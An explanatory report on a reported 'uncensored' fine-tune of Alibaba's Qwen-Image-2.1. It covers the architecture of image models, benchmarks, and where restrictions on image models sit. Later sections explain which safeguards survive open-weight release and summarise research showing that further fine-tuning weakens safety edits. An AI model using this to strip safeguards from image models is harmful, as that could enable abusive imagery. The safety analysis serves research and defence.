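# The uncensored Qwen-Image-2.1 Omni model from Chatr Labs

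## What Chatr Labs released, and the terms needed to follow it

Qwen-Image-2.1 Uncensored Omni is an AI model that generates images from text descriptions and edits existing images from text instructions. According to the short description that accompanies its name, the model comes from a publisher called Chatr Labs, dates from November 2026, and is an unrestricted version of Qwen-Image-2.1. Qwen-Image-2.1 is an image model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which uses the name Qwen for both its AI team and its models.

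Chatr Labs calls the model "uncensored", meaning that it was altered to produce material that the original would not produce or would produce badly. The company says it trained the model on about one million images. It also says the same model can both generate and edit images, which is presumably what "Omni" refers to, and that it comes in nine optimized builds. A build is a downloadable version of the same model in a particular number format or packaging.

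Searches under several spellings of the name found no model card, announcement or press report about the release, so the claims, the month and the website hosting the files are still unconfirmed. A page may well exist, because search indexes can run months behind.

Chatr Labs is just as obscure, and no reliable account of its owners, staff, location or earlier models has surfaced. Two other products have similar names. One is Chatr AI, a companion app on Apple's App Store that lets users design characters, talk to them and generate pictures of them. Nothing found links its maker, Chatr AI LLC, to Chatr Labs, though the app advertises sexual role-play, which might lead someone to connect it with an uncensored image model. The other, described in hunted.space's *Chatr*, is a customer-service chat widget that takes bookings and payments on company websites and has no visible connection to image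 models.

### What a model card would settle

A model card is the page where a publisher describes a model, its training, its licence and its limits. Cards vary in quality and may be biased because publishers write their own, but they are the normal place to look first. This release has no card, so several basic facts are missing.

The exact base model, meaning the model that a later one is built from, is one of them. The name suggests Qwen-Image-2.1, but Alibaba has published more than one model under that number. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) covered the original on September 21. A faster version followed on October 9, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). The name of the Chatr Labs release would fit either. If Chatr Labs published in November, it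 had at most about ten weeks to alter the model and prepare nine builds if it started from the original, or less than eight if it started from the Turbo version.

Alibaba uses the name "Omni" for a separate line of models, including Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which TechNode covered a few days before the image model. Nothing suggests that Chatr Labs used anything from that line, so the name does not help to identify the base model.

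Chatr Labs gives the number of training images, one million, but doesn't say where they came from, who appears in them, whether those people or the photographers agreed, or how anyone checked the collection for illegal material. It also doesn't name the licence, which a model card normally would. The licence matters because Alibaba's terms still apply to altered versions of its model (Qwen's card for the Turbo version carries a licence tagged "qwen-research"). Chatr Labs provides no tests comparing the altered model with the original, and doesn't describe any safeguards it kept or added or say whom the model is for. An artist drawing nudes, a studio making horror films and a website selling fake pictures of real people could all want an "unrestricted" model, but a publisher would choose quite different training images and safeguards for each.

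### Open weights

An image model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly each part of a network responds to its input. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them over a very large number of examples until the network's output is useful. Everything the model has learned about bicycles or brick walls is stored in these numbers. The part of Qwen-Image-2.1 that produces pictures has 7 billion of them, TechNode reported.

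A model has open weights when anyone can download these numbers and run or alter them, whatever the licence permits. The weights come as a set of large files. Alibaba's first Qwen-Image model, published in August 2025, was a 53.97-gigabyte download (Willison, 2025, *Qwen-Image*). Its image network had 20 billion parameters. Stored at two bytes each, as is common, those parameters take up about 40 of the 53.97 gigabytes.

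"Open source" is not equivalent to "open weights", though people often use it that way, as TechNode's headline does. A developer can release a model's weights but withhold the training pictures and the code used to produce them. Outsiders can then use and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The licence is a separate matter. Willison noted that the 2025 model came under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, but the tag on the Turbo card shows that Alibaba does not publish all its image models on those terms.

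Open weights matter here because users can download them and run the model on their own computers. A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, inspect the picture before delivering it, keep a log, or close the user's account. It can't do any of this when the model runs on the user's computer, where any remaining restriction has to be in the weights themselves or in software that the user can remove. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reported that Alibaba's model runs on hardware such as the RTX 3090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers, and produces a picture in under 30 seconds.

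### The three parts, and a red bicycle

The model consists of three networks that work in sequence: a text encoder, a diffusion transformer and a VAE (variational autoencoder). *Qwen-Image-fork*, chaitnya26's copy of Alibaba's 2025 model, has a folder for each network. Two smaller folders hold a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces, and a scheduler, which plans the steps described below. The newer Qwen-Image-2.1 is divided in the same way. Unsloth, a company that prepares models for home computers, repackaged only the diffusion transformer in *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF* and tells users to download the other two parts as well.

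Suppose a user types "a red bicycle leaning against a white wall".

The text encoder, which runs first, is a language model that turns the user's words and any input pictures into numbers that guide the rest of the process. The tokenizer splits the sentence into words or fragments of words. The encoder then produces a long list of numbers for each piece, taking into account the words before it, so that the numbers for "bicycle" reflect that it is red and those for "wall" that it is white. When this goes wrong, the user may get a white bicycle and a red wall. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1* describes the encoder in Alibaba's model as Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model slightly larger than the network that makes the picture.

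So far there is no image. The diffusion transformer makes one, starting from a grid of random numbers that would look like television static if anyone displayed it. The network takes in this grid, the encoder's numbers, and a value that indicates how much noise remains. It then computes how the grid should change to look less like static and more like a picture that fits the description. One such pass is a denoising step. In a formulation that many recent image models share, the update is

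z_new = z − Δt · v(z, t, c)

where z is the current grid, t is the noise level (1 for pure static, 0 for a finished picture), c stands for the encoder's numbers, v is the network's output, and Δt is the size of the step, which the scheduler sets. The network supplies a direction and the scheduler decides how far to move along it. Then the whole calculation runs again on the slightly cleaner grid.

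Early steps tend to settle the large features, such as where the wall ends and which way the bicycle faces, and later steps fill in details like the spokes and the texture of the plaster. Starting from a different grid of static gives a different bicycle, so the same sentence can produce many different pictures. Alibaba's original model takes 40 steps by default and the Turbo version takes 8, according to gen-ai.news. Turbo has the same number of parameters as the original, but Alibaba trained it to do in a few large steps what the original does in many small ones, a technique known as step distillation.

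The last step produces a grid that a screen cannot yet display. To save computation, the diffusion transformer works on a compressed form of the picture, and the VAE translates between that form and ordinary pixels. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers. A VAE that shrinks each side eightfold and keeps 16 values at each point, which is fairly typical, leaves about 262,000, a twelfth as many. At the end, the VAE expands the grid into the finished photograph of a red bicycle. It does not receive the user's sentence, but it affects fidelity, and a poor VAE may smear thin spokes or small lettering however well the other two parts have worked.

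Editing uses the same parts but also takes a picture as input. If the user supplies the finished photograph and types "make the bicycle green", the model needs information about both what the photograph shows and how it looks in detail. For an earlier editing model, Qwen (2025) described sending the input picture to both the language model, for its meaning, and the VAE, for its appearance. In that case the VAE works in reverse, compressing the photograph before the diffusion transformer starts.

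Chatr Labs might have changed any of the three parts of Alibaba's model. For example, it could have retrained the diffusion transformer and left the rest alone, or replaced the text encoder with a version that handles certain words differently. The description of the release does not specify which parts changed.

### Fine-tuning, and why open models gather altered versions

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a bicycle maker might have a thousand captioned photographs of its own frames and want a model that draws them correctly. For an image model, the usual procedure resembles the original training. The VAE compresses a photograph, the software adds a known amount of noise to the compressed version, and the diffusion transformer uses the caption to estimate how to undo the noise. The software then measures the error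 and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the model draws this maker's frames rather than generic bicycles.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch, because the model can already draw shadows, perspective and metal surfaces and has to learn only the new subject. It also tends to leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged. A small publisher can offer what looks like a complete image model because most of the ability comes from the base model.

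Third parties quickly publish their own versions of a popular open model, many of them made without further training. chaitnya26's posting is a duplicate. Unsloth changed the number format so that the model fits on smaller machines. abenzerps did the same for the Turbo version, offering it in several formats as *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*. The nine builds in the Chatr Labs release are presumably similar repackaging, done after whatever retraining came first.

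Counts of altered versions should be read with care for the same reason. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, displays a family tree for many of them. The tree on Osaurus' *Qwen-Image · mflux · 6-bit* page shows 84 models under the heading "Finetuned" for Alibaba's 2025 Qwen-Image. One of the 84 is the Osaurus model, which Osaurus describes as a build in a smaller number format for Apple computers. So not all 84 are retrained models, and it is unclear how many are. The figure does show that dozens of outside versions of one model can accumulate on one site.

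People make and share modified versions mostly for practical reasons. Model files are easy to copy. The developer publishes one general model, but users have different hardware and want images of different subjects, and anyone who has made a suitable version can post it on a sharing site. Some users want what the developer chose to leave out, and open weights let them train it in without asking. The developer can delete its own files or change the terms for its next model, but copies already on other people's computers will keep working.

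All this makes a release like the one credited to Chatr Labs quite ordinary, and so fairly plausible, but doesn't confirm any of it. Anyone can put "Qwen-Image-2.1" in a file name, so the name doesn't prove what a model is based on. If the files become available, some of the claims will be easy to test. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a comparison with Alibaba's files should show whether one model descends from the other, and probably whether the starting point was the original or the Turbo version. The finished weights won't show how many training images were used, so readers will have to take the publisher's word for that number unless Chatr Labs shares its data or records.

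In the table, "attributed" means that the description of the release credits the claim to Chatr Labs, but no known page from the publisher confirms it.

| Claim or fact | Stated by the publisher? | Checked by someone else? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in November 2026 | Attributed | No check found | A dated page with the files |
| Built on Qwen-Image-2.1 | Attributed; exact version unknown | No check found | Comparing the weights with Alibaba's |
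| Unrestricted output | Attributed | No check found | The same tests on both models |
| About one million training images | Attributed; source of the images unknown | No check found | The publisher's data or records |
| One model for making and editing | Attributed | Reported of Alibaba's base model only | Running both tasks |
| Nine optimized builds | Attributed; formats unknown | No check found | Counting and opening the files |
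| Licence, safeguards, intended users | Unknown | Unknown | A model card |

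## One model for making and editing images

"Omni" probably means that one set of weights handles both text-to-image generation and instruction-based editing. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) calls Qwen-Image-2.1's predecessor "omni-capable" because it generates and edits images within a single framework.

More often, "omni" refers to models that also handle sound or video. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, accepts text, images, video and audio. According to *Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights*, one transformer writes the answer, another turns it into speech codes, and a decoder converts those into sound. The description of the Chatr Labs release mentions neither sound nor video.

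The term "unified" is also unclear. *HiUni* (2026), a paper on combining image understanding and generation, lists Qwen-Image-2.1 under "editing-only" models, although the model also generates images. The paper's "unified multimodal" group contains systems like Bagel, which can also answer questions about an image.

A website can also offer both tasks by using two separate models. Its software sends a request to the editing model if the user has uploaded a picture and to the generating model if not, and the user may never notice. Someone running the models on a home computer is more likely to notice, because they have to store two image networks. With Alibaba's 2025 models, each would take up about 40 gigabytes.

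Image generation and editing share a diffusion transformer, so fine-tuning it on one task changes the weights that the other uses. Editing can therefore get better or worse even if the new training data contains no edits. "One model" is a slight simplification, since the text encoder and the VAE are separate networks.

### How Alibaba merged the two tasks

Alibaba's first Qwen-Image, from August 2025, had 20 billion parameters and made pictures from text. For editing, the company trained a separate model, Qwen-Image-Edit, on top of it. Qwen said this model extended Qwen-Image's skill at lettering to existing pictures, so a user could correct the wording on a sign or poster. Alibaba then continued both lines, with later versions including Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 for editing and Qwen-Image-2512 for generation. The numbers apparently stand for November and December 2025.

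Qwen-Image-Layered, another separate model from December 2025, took a different approach to editing. An ordinary picture file fuses everything onto one canvas, so a model that recolours a bicycle can easily disturb the wall behind it (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Qwen-Image-Layered splits the picture into layers, much as design software does, so that a user can change the bicycle's layer without altering the wall's.

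Qwen-Image-2.0 merged image generation and editing into one model. Everypixel's *Qwen Image 2.0* dates it to February 2026. It had 7 billion parameters, about a third as many as its predecessor. The Qwen team spent months bringing the two development lines together, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The September release, Qwen-Image-2.1, also does both, and Qwen's model card for the October Turbo version covers both generation and editing.

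Other developers were also moving toward single models for making and editing images. *DreamLite* (2026), a March paper about a small model for phones and similar devices, describes large image models as increasingly unified and gives FLUX.2 as an example. But in August, *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) noted that strong open models often still relied on very large networks or on separate versions for generation and editing.

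"Omni" adds little information about what the Chatr Labs release can do, because both of its likely base models, the original Qwen-Image-2.1 and the Turbo version, could already generate and edit images. The word would be informative if it meant that the "uncensored" behaviour applies to both tasks, but the description doesn't include that claim.

Whether it does may depend on the training images. A model can learn to generate images from captioned pictures, but an editing example needs a picture from before the change, an instruction, and a picture from after it. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Alibaba began with nine generation examples for every editing example and later moved to a ratio of seven to three. If Chatr Labs' million images were all single captioned pictures, the new model would still inherit the ability to edit from Alibaba's model. Some of what it learned about new subjects might also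 carry over to editing, since it uses the same weights for both tasks. But it might edit less accurately than before, which could be tested by running the same edits on both models.

### Inside Qwen-Image-2.1

The diffusion transformer in Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion parameters in 32 layers. It works on tokens, which are short lists of numbers that each stand for a piece of text or a small patch of an image. The tokens pass through the layers in order, and each layer adjusts them.

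The layers are "single-stream", so text and image tokens go through the same weights. Some other image transformers use separate weights for text and images, and the two kinds of token exchange information only at certain points. Sharing weights avoids duplicate parameters, which is probably useful in a small model, but the same weights must then handle two very different kinds of data.

The text encoder, Qwen3-VL, is a vision-language model, so it can process a photograph and an instruction together and identify which object "the bicycle" refers to. Alibaba trained Qwen-Image-2.0's diffusion transformer with the encoder frozen, so the encoder's weights did not change.

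TechNode reports that the newer model can combine up to ten reference images in one picture and make local edits, which change only part of a picture. For example, a user could supply images of a person, a jacket, a chair and a room, and ask for a picture of the person wearing the jacket and sitting in the chair in that room.

The model produces 2K images in several shapes. A square 2K image is usually 2,048 pixels on each side, or about 4.2 million pixels in total. This resolution is native, meaning the model generates the image at this size, whereas some systems make a smaller one and enlarge it.

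Qwen-Image-2.1 can produce and edit transparent images as well. Besides its colour, each pixel in such an image has an opacity α between 0 and 1. When software places the image over a background, the colour on screen is

shown = α · foreground + (1 − α) · background

A pixel with α = 0 is invisible, and one with α = 1 hides whatever is behind it. Values in between are useful for hair, glass and soft shadows. A designer can put a picture of a bicycle with a transparent background on any page without first cutting the bicycle out of a white rectangle.

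Less is clear about the VAE in Qwen-Image-2.1, but the technical report describes the one in Qwen-Image-2.0. It shrinks each side of a picture sixteenfold and keeps 64 values at each point, whereas the 2025 model's VAE shrank each side eightfold and kept 16. Both produce the same amount of data, but the newer grid has a quarter as many points for the diffusion transformer to process.

Alibaba tested both VAEs by compressing and decompressing pictures, then comparing the results with the originals. It measured the match by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is closer. Both VAEs scored 33.42 decibels on ordinary photographs, but on pictures full of text the newer one scored 32.81 and the older one 36.63. The stronger compression therefore made small lettering somewhat less accurate, although the report emphasises that the newer VAE does well compared with others at the same compression.

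### One edit from start to finish

Suppose the photograph of the red bicycle is 1,024 pixels on each side and the instruction is again "make the bicycle green". The steps below follow the technical report for Qwen-Image-2.0, and Qwen-Image-2.1 probably works much the same way.

Qwen3-VL first processes the photograph and the instruction together. The numbers it produces for "bicycle" now carry information about this particular bicycle, including where it stands and what is around it. It also produces numbers for the photograph, but the software replaces them with the VAE's compressed version. The diffusion transformer then receives

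h = Concat(E_x, h_y)

where E_x is the compressed photograph, h_y is the encoder's output for the instruction, and Concat means that the software joins them into one sequence.

Sixteenfold compression turns the photograph into a grid of 64 by 64 points. The software adds a second grid of the same size, filled with random noise, which will become the edited picture. The diffusion transformer then runs its 40 denoising steps, changing only the noisy grid. The VAE expands the finished grid into a picture of a green bicycle.

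This process regenerates the whole picture, including the wall. The wall looks the same only if the network reproduces it closely from the compressed photograph. In a poor edit, the bicycle turns green, but the plaster also changes texture or a pedal moves.

A good edit therefore has to carry out the instruction and preserve everything else. Alibaba scored the two separately in the last stage of training Qwen-Image-2.0. Its report also shows how an edit can succeed at one and fail at the other. The task was to put a carrot and a tissue in front of a cat and add a hat from a second photograph. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 changed the colour and pattern of the cat's fur, while Qwen-Image-2.0 kept the cat as it was. Alibaba chose the example, so it doesn't show how often either model makes this error.

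When the user supplies only words, the sequence has no photograph, but the rest of the process is the same. One network can therefore both make and edit images.

### Attention, masks and stored computation

Inside each layer, tokens exchange information through a calculation called attention. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens and mixes their values according to how well they match:

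w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j

Here q_i is the query of token i, k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of the query and key lists. The weight w_ij determines how much token j contributes to the new version of token i. For example, a patch of the unfinished bicycle might give a high weight to the word "green" and to the matching patch of the photograph.

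A mask determines which tokens each token can draw on. Qwen-Image-2.1 applies a causal mask to text, so each text token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. In "make the bicycle green", the token for "bicycle" can use "make" and "the" but not "green".

That rule would make little sense within a picture, which has no natural reading order. If the tokens ran from top left to bottom right, the network would have to process the top of the wall without any information about the ground. Qwen-Image-2.1 therefore masks images by chunk. Each picture is one chunk, and its tokens can all draw on one another and on earlier chunks, but not on later ones.

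The unfinished picture comes last, so its tokens can use the instruction and every reference image, but the input tokens cannot use the picture. The inputs stay the same through all 40 steps, and so do their keys and values, as long as the changing noise level does not enter their calculation. The software can therefore compute these keys and values once and reuse them at every later step. Chatbots use the same technique, called a key-value cache, to avoid reprocessing a whole conversation for each new word.

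Without such a mask, the tokens of a reference photograph would attend to the noisy grid. The grid changes at every step, so the network would have to process the photograph again each time.

Let R be the number of input tokens, N the number of output tokens and S the number of denoising steps. Recomputing everything at every step means processing S · (R + N) tokens, and storing the inputs reduces this to R + S · N.

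The token counts here assume the VAE of Qwen-Image-2.0 and one token for each point in the compressed grid. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels then has 4,096 tokens, and one of 2,048 by 2,048 has 16,384. The table uses these counts and assumes 40 steps and reference images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It leaves out the instruction, which is short by comparison.

| Reference images | Output size | Tokens processed, recomputing inputs | Tokens processed, storing inputs | Reduction |
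|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 327,680 | 167,936 | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,802,240 | 204,800 | 8.8 times |
| 10 | 2,048 × 2,048 | 2,293,760 | 696,320 | 3.3 times |

With ten references and a 1,024-pixel output, storing the inputs removes about 89% of the token processing. Over the 40 steps, the number of token pairs that attention compares in each layer falls by about 90%, from about 81 billion to 8.3 billion. Editing a single photograph saves only about half of the token processing, because the new picture is as large as the input and the model must process it at every step. Turbo also benefits less because it reuses the stored inputs over only eight steps. With ten references, its token processing falls by a factor of about 4.9.

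These figures are operation counts, so the time a user saves may be quite different. The text encoder and the VAE still have to run, and the stored keys and values take up memory. The mask also prevents the tokens of an earlier reference image from attending to a later one, so the model can compare the two only in the tokens of the new picture.

### Benchmark results

The scores below are for Alibaba's models and their rivals. No scores have surfaced for the Chatr Labs version, and fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's scores.

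Alibaba claims that Qwen-Image-2.1 beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on the company's internal benchmarks, Martindale reported. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's benchmarks in detail, although it may not be the one behind this claim. That benchmark tests text-to-image generation, but not editing, with 1,000 prompts, half of them short and half long, each in Chinese and English. Professional artists helped write the prompts.

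An AI judge, a fine-tuned Qwen model, checks each picture against up to 56 details, such as whether lettering is accurate or objects obey physics. It rates each detail a fail (0 points), a pass (60) or an "excel" (100). The benchmark averages related details into 23 abilities, the abilities into five broad categories, and the categories into an overall score. For example, an ability whose two details get a pass and an excel scores 80. If the category's only other ability scores 0, the category scores 40.

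To train the judge, Alibaba used more than 130,000 pictures rated by 80 art-school graduates, who did not know which model had made which picture. Li and colleagues then tested 18 models. Some of their results for Chinese prompts were:

| Model | Developer | Quality | Creative generation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 58.65 | 75.23 | 64.69 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | Google | 54.77 | 67.05 | 59.82 |
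| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 55.14 | 66.35 | 59.65 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 55.67 | 66.23 | 59.45 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | Alibaba | 54.39 | 64.94 | 57.84 |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 52.55 | 65.29 | 57.22 |
| Qwen Image 2512 | Alibaba | 51.76 | 50.19 | 52.06 |
| Qwen Image | Alibaba | 48.44 | 47.30 | 49.23 |

The tests took place in or before May 2026, so Qwen-Image-2.1 is not among the 18. To beat Nano Banana 2.0 on this benchmark, it would need more than 59.82 points, about two more than Qwen Image 2.0 Pro scored. That seems plausible, since Alibaba had gained nearly nine points since its first model. Qwen-Image-2.1 would need a much larger gain to come close to GPT Image 2. The best model scored only 20.9 on anatomy, the lowest top score of any category, so a fine-tuned version probably has the most room to improve on its base in pictures of people.

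Alibaba's own best model came fifth, so the company did not rig the benchmark in any obvious way. The judge also ranked the 18 models much as human experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English, where 1 means identical order. But the models' scores span 16.5 points, so these correlations are weaker evidence that the judge can separate two models half a point apart, and Nano Banana 2.0 and GPT Image 1.5 swap places when the prompts are in English.

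The score may also overstate how much people like Qwen-Image-2.1's pictures if Alibaba used the judge to train the model, because the model may have learned to produce what this particular judge scores highly. Li and colleagues recommend the judge as a guide for developing new models, but it is unclear whether Alibaba used it that way.

Human votes avoid the problem of an AI judge. On LMArena, users compare two pictures made from the same prompt without knowing which models produced them. On April 22, 2026, Qwen-Image-2.0 ranked ninth there overall and first among Chinese models, with an Elo rating of 1168 (a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons). It finished ahead of the original Nano Banana, an older model than the one in Alibaba's September claim. Everypixel reported that Qwen-Image-2.0 ranked first on AI Arena, another site with blind votes. The gap between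 first and ninth suggests that rankings depend a good deal on the site. Both rankings are for the predecessor of Qwen-Image-2.1, so they are only a rough guide to the newer model.

The most useful outside evidence on Qwen-Image-2.1 itself is about editing, and it is less favorable. *HiUni* reports two sets of editing scores, in which the model averages 6.73 and 6.92. The older Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which has nearly three times as many parameters, averages 7.19 and 7.17, and Bagel averages 6.31 and 6.27.

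Most of the gap between the two Alibaba models comes from one of the eleven categories, where Qwen-Image-2.1 scores 4.29 and 5.31 in the two sets of results, against 7.48 and 7.34 for the larger specialist model it replaced. Without that category, the averages would be 6.98 against 7.16 in one set and 7.09 against 7.16 in the other. The layout of the results matches GEdit-Bench, a public editing test with English and Chinese versions. If that is the test, the weak category is probably removing an object from a picture. On this evidence, Qwen-Image-2.1 edits almost as well as the specialist apart from one serious weakness, which a version fine-tuned from it could easily share.

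## What "uncensored" means for an image model

The label "uncensored" is more familiar from chatbots. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried it or a similar tag in July 2026, and explains that these tags mean someone removed a model's safety filters and guardrails. An uncensored chatbot answers questions that the original would refuse.

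A diffusion transformer can't reply in words, so restrictions on image models take forms other than written refusals. The label "uncensored" covers at least three situations that a user could easily confuse.

Suppose an art teacher asks three image systems for a nude figure of the kind students draw in life classes, and none produces a usable picture. In the first, a language model processes the request and returns a refusal instead of passing it on. In the second, the image model was trained on pictures that included no nudes, so it draws the figure in clothes or with the smooth body of a shop mannequin. In the third, the image model draws the figure well, but the company's software detects nudity and displays a black square. Only the second system is limited by what its image model can draw, so it is the only one whose "uncensored" version would need training on new pictures.

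### Where a restriction can sit

Developers and hosts can restrict an image model at seven points:

| Place | What the restriction does | Does it travel with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out certain pictures, so the model never learns to draw them | Yes, as a gap in the model's abilities |
| Later training | Steers the model away from something it has learned | Yes, though further training can weaken it |
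| Text encoder | Represents some words or names poorly | Yes, if the encoder is part of the download |
| Prompt rewriting | Changes or declines a request before the image model receives it | Only if the developer supplies the rewriter and the user runs it |
| Filter on finished pictures | Blocks a picture after the model has made it | Sometimes, as a separate program |
| Hosted service | Blocks words, keeps logs, closes accounts | No |
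| Licence | Forbids certain uses | The terms still apply, but they don't change what the model can draw |

A filter on finished pictures is easy to mistake for part of the model, because some developers include it in the same download. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model that the company Stability AI released in August 2022, came with one. Boykis (2022), a machine-learning engineer, explains how it works. The software converts each finished picture into a list of numbers using CLIP, a network trained to give matching pictures and text similar numbers. It then compares the list with stored ones for unwanted concepts:

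s_k = (e · c_k) / (‖e‖ ‖c_k‖)

Here e is the list for the picture and c_k is the list for concept k. The score s_k approaches 1 as the two lists become more alike. If any score passes the threshold for its concept, the user gets a black image, as Boykis did after asking for dolphins.

*DiffusionDB* (2022) reports that its large collection of pictures people had made with Stable Diffusion still contained sexual images that both the filter and human moderators had missed. So a model with a working filter can look partly "uncensored" and can also make harmless requests look forbidden.

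### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, it had changed both the training data and the text encoder, and users had trouble telling the effects of the two changes apart.

The company trained its models on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned web pictures. For version 2.0, it first removed "not safe for work" (NSFW) material, which here mostly means nudity and sex. A detector scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. The model card on Microsoft's Azure site gives the cut-off as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. This cut-off excluded even a picture with a score of 0.2, which was probably harmless by the detector's estimate.

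Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained on Discord that the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornographic ones (Fortune, 2022). It faced this choice because image models can combine things they have learned separately. A model that can draw both children and sexual content might put them together even if its training data contained no abuse images.

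Users reported losing nudity, celebrities and the styles of particular artists. Adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy painter whose name had become popular in prompts, no longer gave the expected result. Many assumed that Stability AI had deleted the artists' work, but Mostaque denied it. The Decoder attributed the change to the text encoder, because Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a version trained by LAION. Rutkowski's pictures could still be in the training data, even if the new encoder connected his name to them only weakly. Fortune's report also attributes the loss of celebrities to the encoder, while The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* blames the choice of training data.

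Some users objected to the principle, and others to the quality of the results. Creative Bloq quotes one who said "They have nerfed the model" and another who complained that the detector reacted to "every other classical painting". The second complaint was surely exaggerated, but it had some basis.

Version 2.1 followed about two weeks later. Stability AI acknowledged that its filter had removed many ordinary pictures of people and made the model worse at drawing them. The company trained version 2.0 further with a looser setting, which still excluded adult content, to restore pictures of people, including many that the detector had wrongly rejected.

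The filter reduced sexual output, but *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that later tests found the 2.x models could still produce explicit images.

### Filtering mistakes and their cost

Developers of image models still commonly filter their data this way. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), for example, describes using an existing NSFW detector to remove potentially inappropriate pictures. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large training collection for image models, found that pictures changed gradually from clearly safe to explicit as their detector scores rose, so a filter needs a cutoff somewhere along that scale. Its developers used three detectors and set the threshold for one of them by hand. Another team could reasonably have chosen a different threshold, which would have kept more swimwear or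 removed more Renaissance nudes.

Accuracy figures can make a filter's results sound better than they are. *DataComp* (2023) measured LAION's image filter at 96.1% on a test set with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe pictures, but most web pictures are safe. Suppose that 3% of a million pictures are unsafe and that the filter misclassifies 3.9% of both the safe and the unsafe ones. It removes 28,830 of the 30,000 unsafe pictures and misses 1,170. It also removes 37,830 of the 970,000 safe ones, so more than half of the pictures it discards are safe. A stricter cut-off would miss fewer unsafe pictures but discard more safe ones.

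The 3% is only an assumption, but a manual check also found many false positives. *DiffusionDB* compared hand labels for 5,000 randomly chosen pictures with the output of another NSFW detector. Only 31.5% of the pictures the detector had flagged were NSFW.

The harmless pictures lost, some tens of thousands in every million, are likely to cluster among paintings, medical illustrations, beach photographs and other pictures with a lot of bare skin. The finished model will then be weak in those areas. Losing the same number at random may not matter much for a general image model.

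Even a perfectly accurate filter can have side effects. Creţu and colleagues trained image models after filtering children out of the data, as some child-safety organisations recommend when the data also contains adult sexual content. The models had trouble generating playgrounds and were less likely to show young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". They also mention an earlier model whose developers had removed all pictures of people from the training data. That model could not draw people, which prevents much harm but rules out most uses of an image model.

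Some developers prefer to keep unwanted pictures in the training data and caption them accurately. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) lists what the company Krea excluded from the first stage of training, such as duplicates and AI-generated pictures, and the list doesn't mention sexual material. To improve image quality, the report argues for training on well-captioned undesirable pictures so that the model learns what to avoid and a developer can later steer it away from them. This is less convincing as a safety measure for open weights, because the model can still make such pictures and anyone can steer it back toward them.

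### Do safeguards survive further training?

Developers have to filter the data before training, and few will retrain a large model because of something they missed. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) notes that unsafe concepts often remain even after filtering. Researchers have therefore developed methods, usually called concept removal or unlearning, that alter a finished model so that it stops drawing a particular thing. For a model with open weights, the important test is whether the change lasts when someone else trains the model further.

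*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined this with two open image models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. The researchers first altered each model to suppress unsafe content, including violence and nudity. Then they fine-tuned it for an unrelated purpose, such as imitating the style of a cartoon. At each stage they gave the model 50 prompts from a public set of risky requests, and human raters judged the pictures. With Stable Diffusion they tried three fine-tuning procedures, labelled A, B and C below.

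| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| With safety change | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Then fine-tuned, A | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Then fine-tuned, B | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Then fine-tuned, C | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| FLUX, original | 37 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| With safety change | 43 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Then fine-tuned | 40 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

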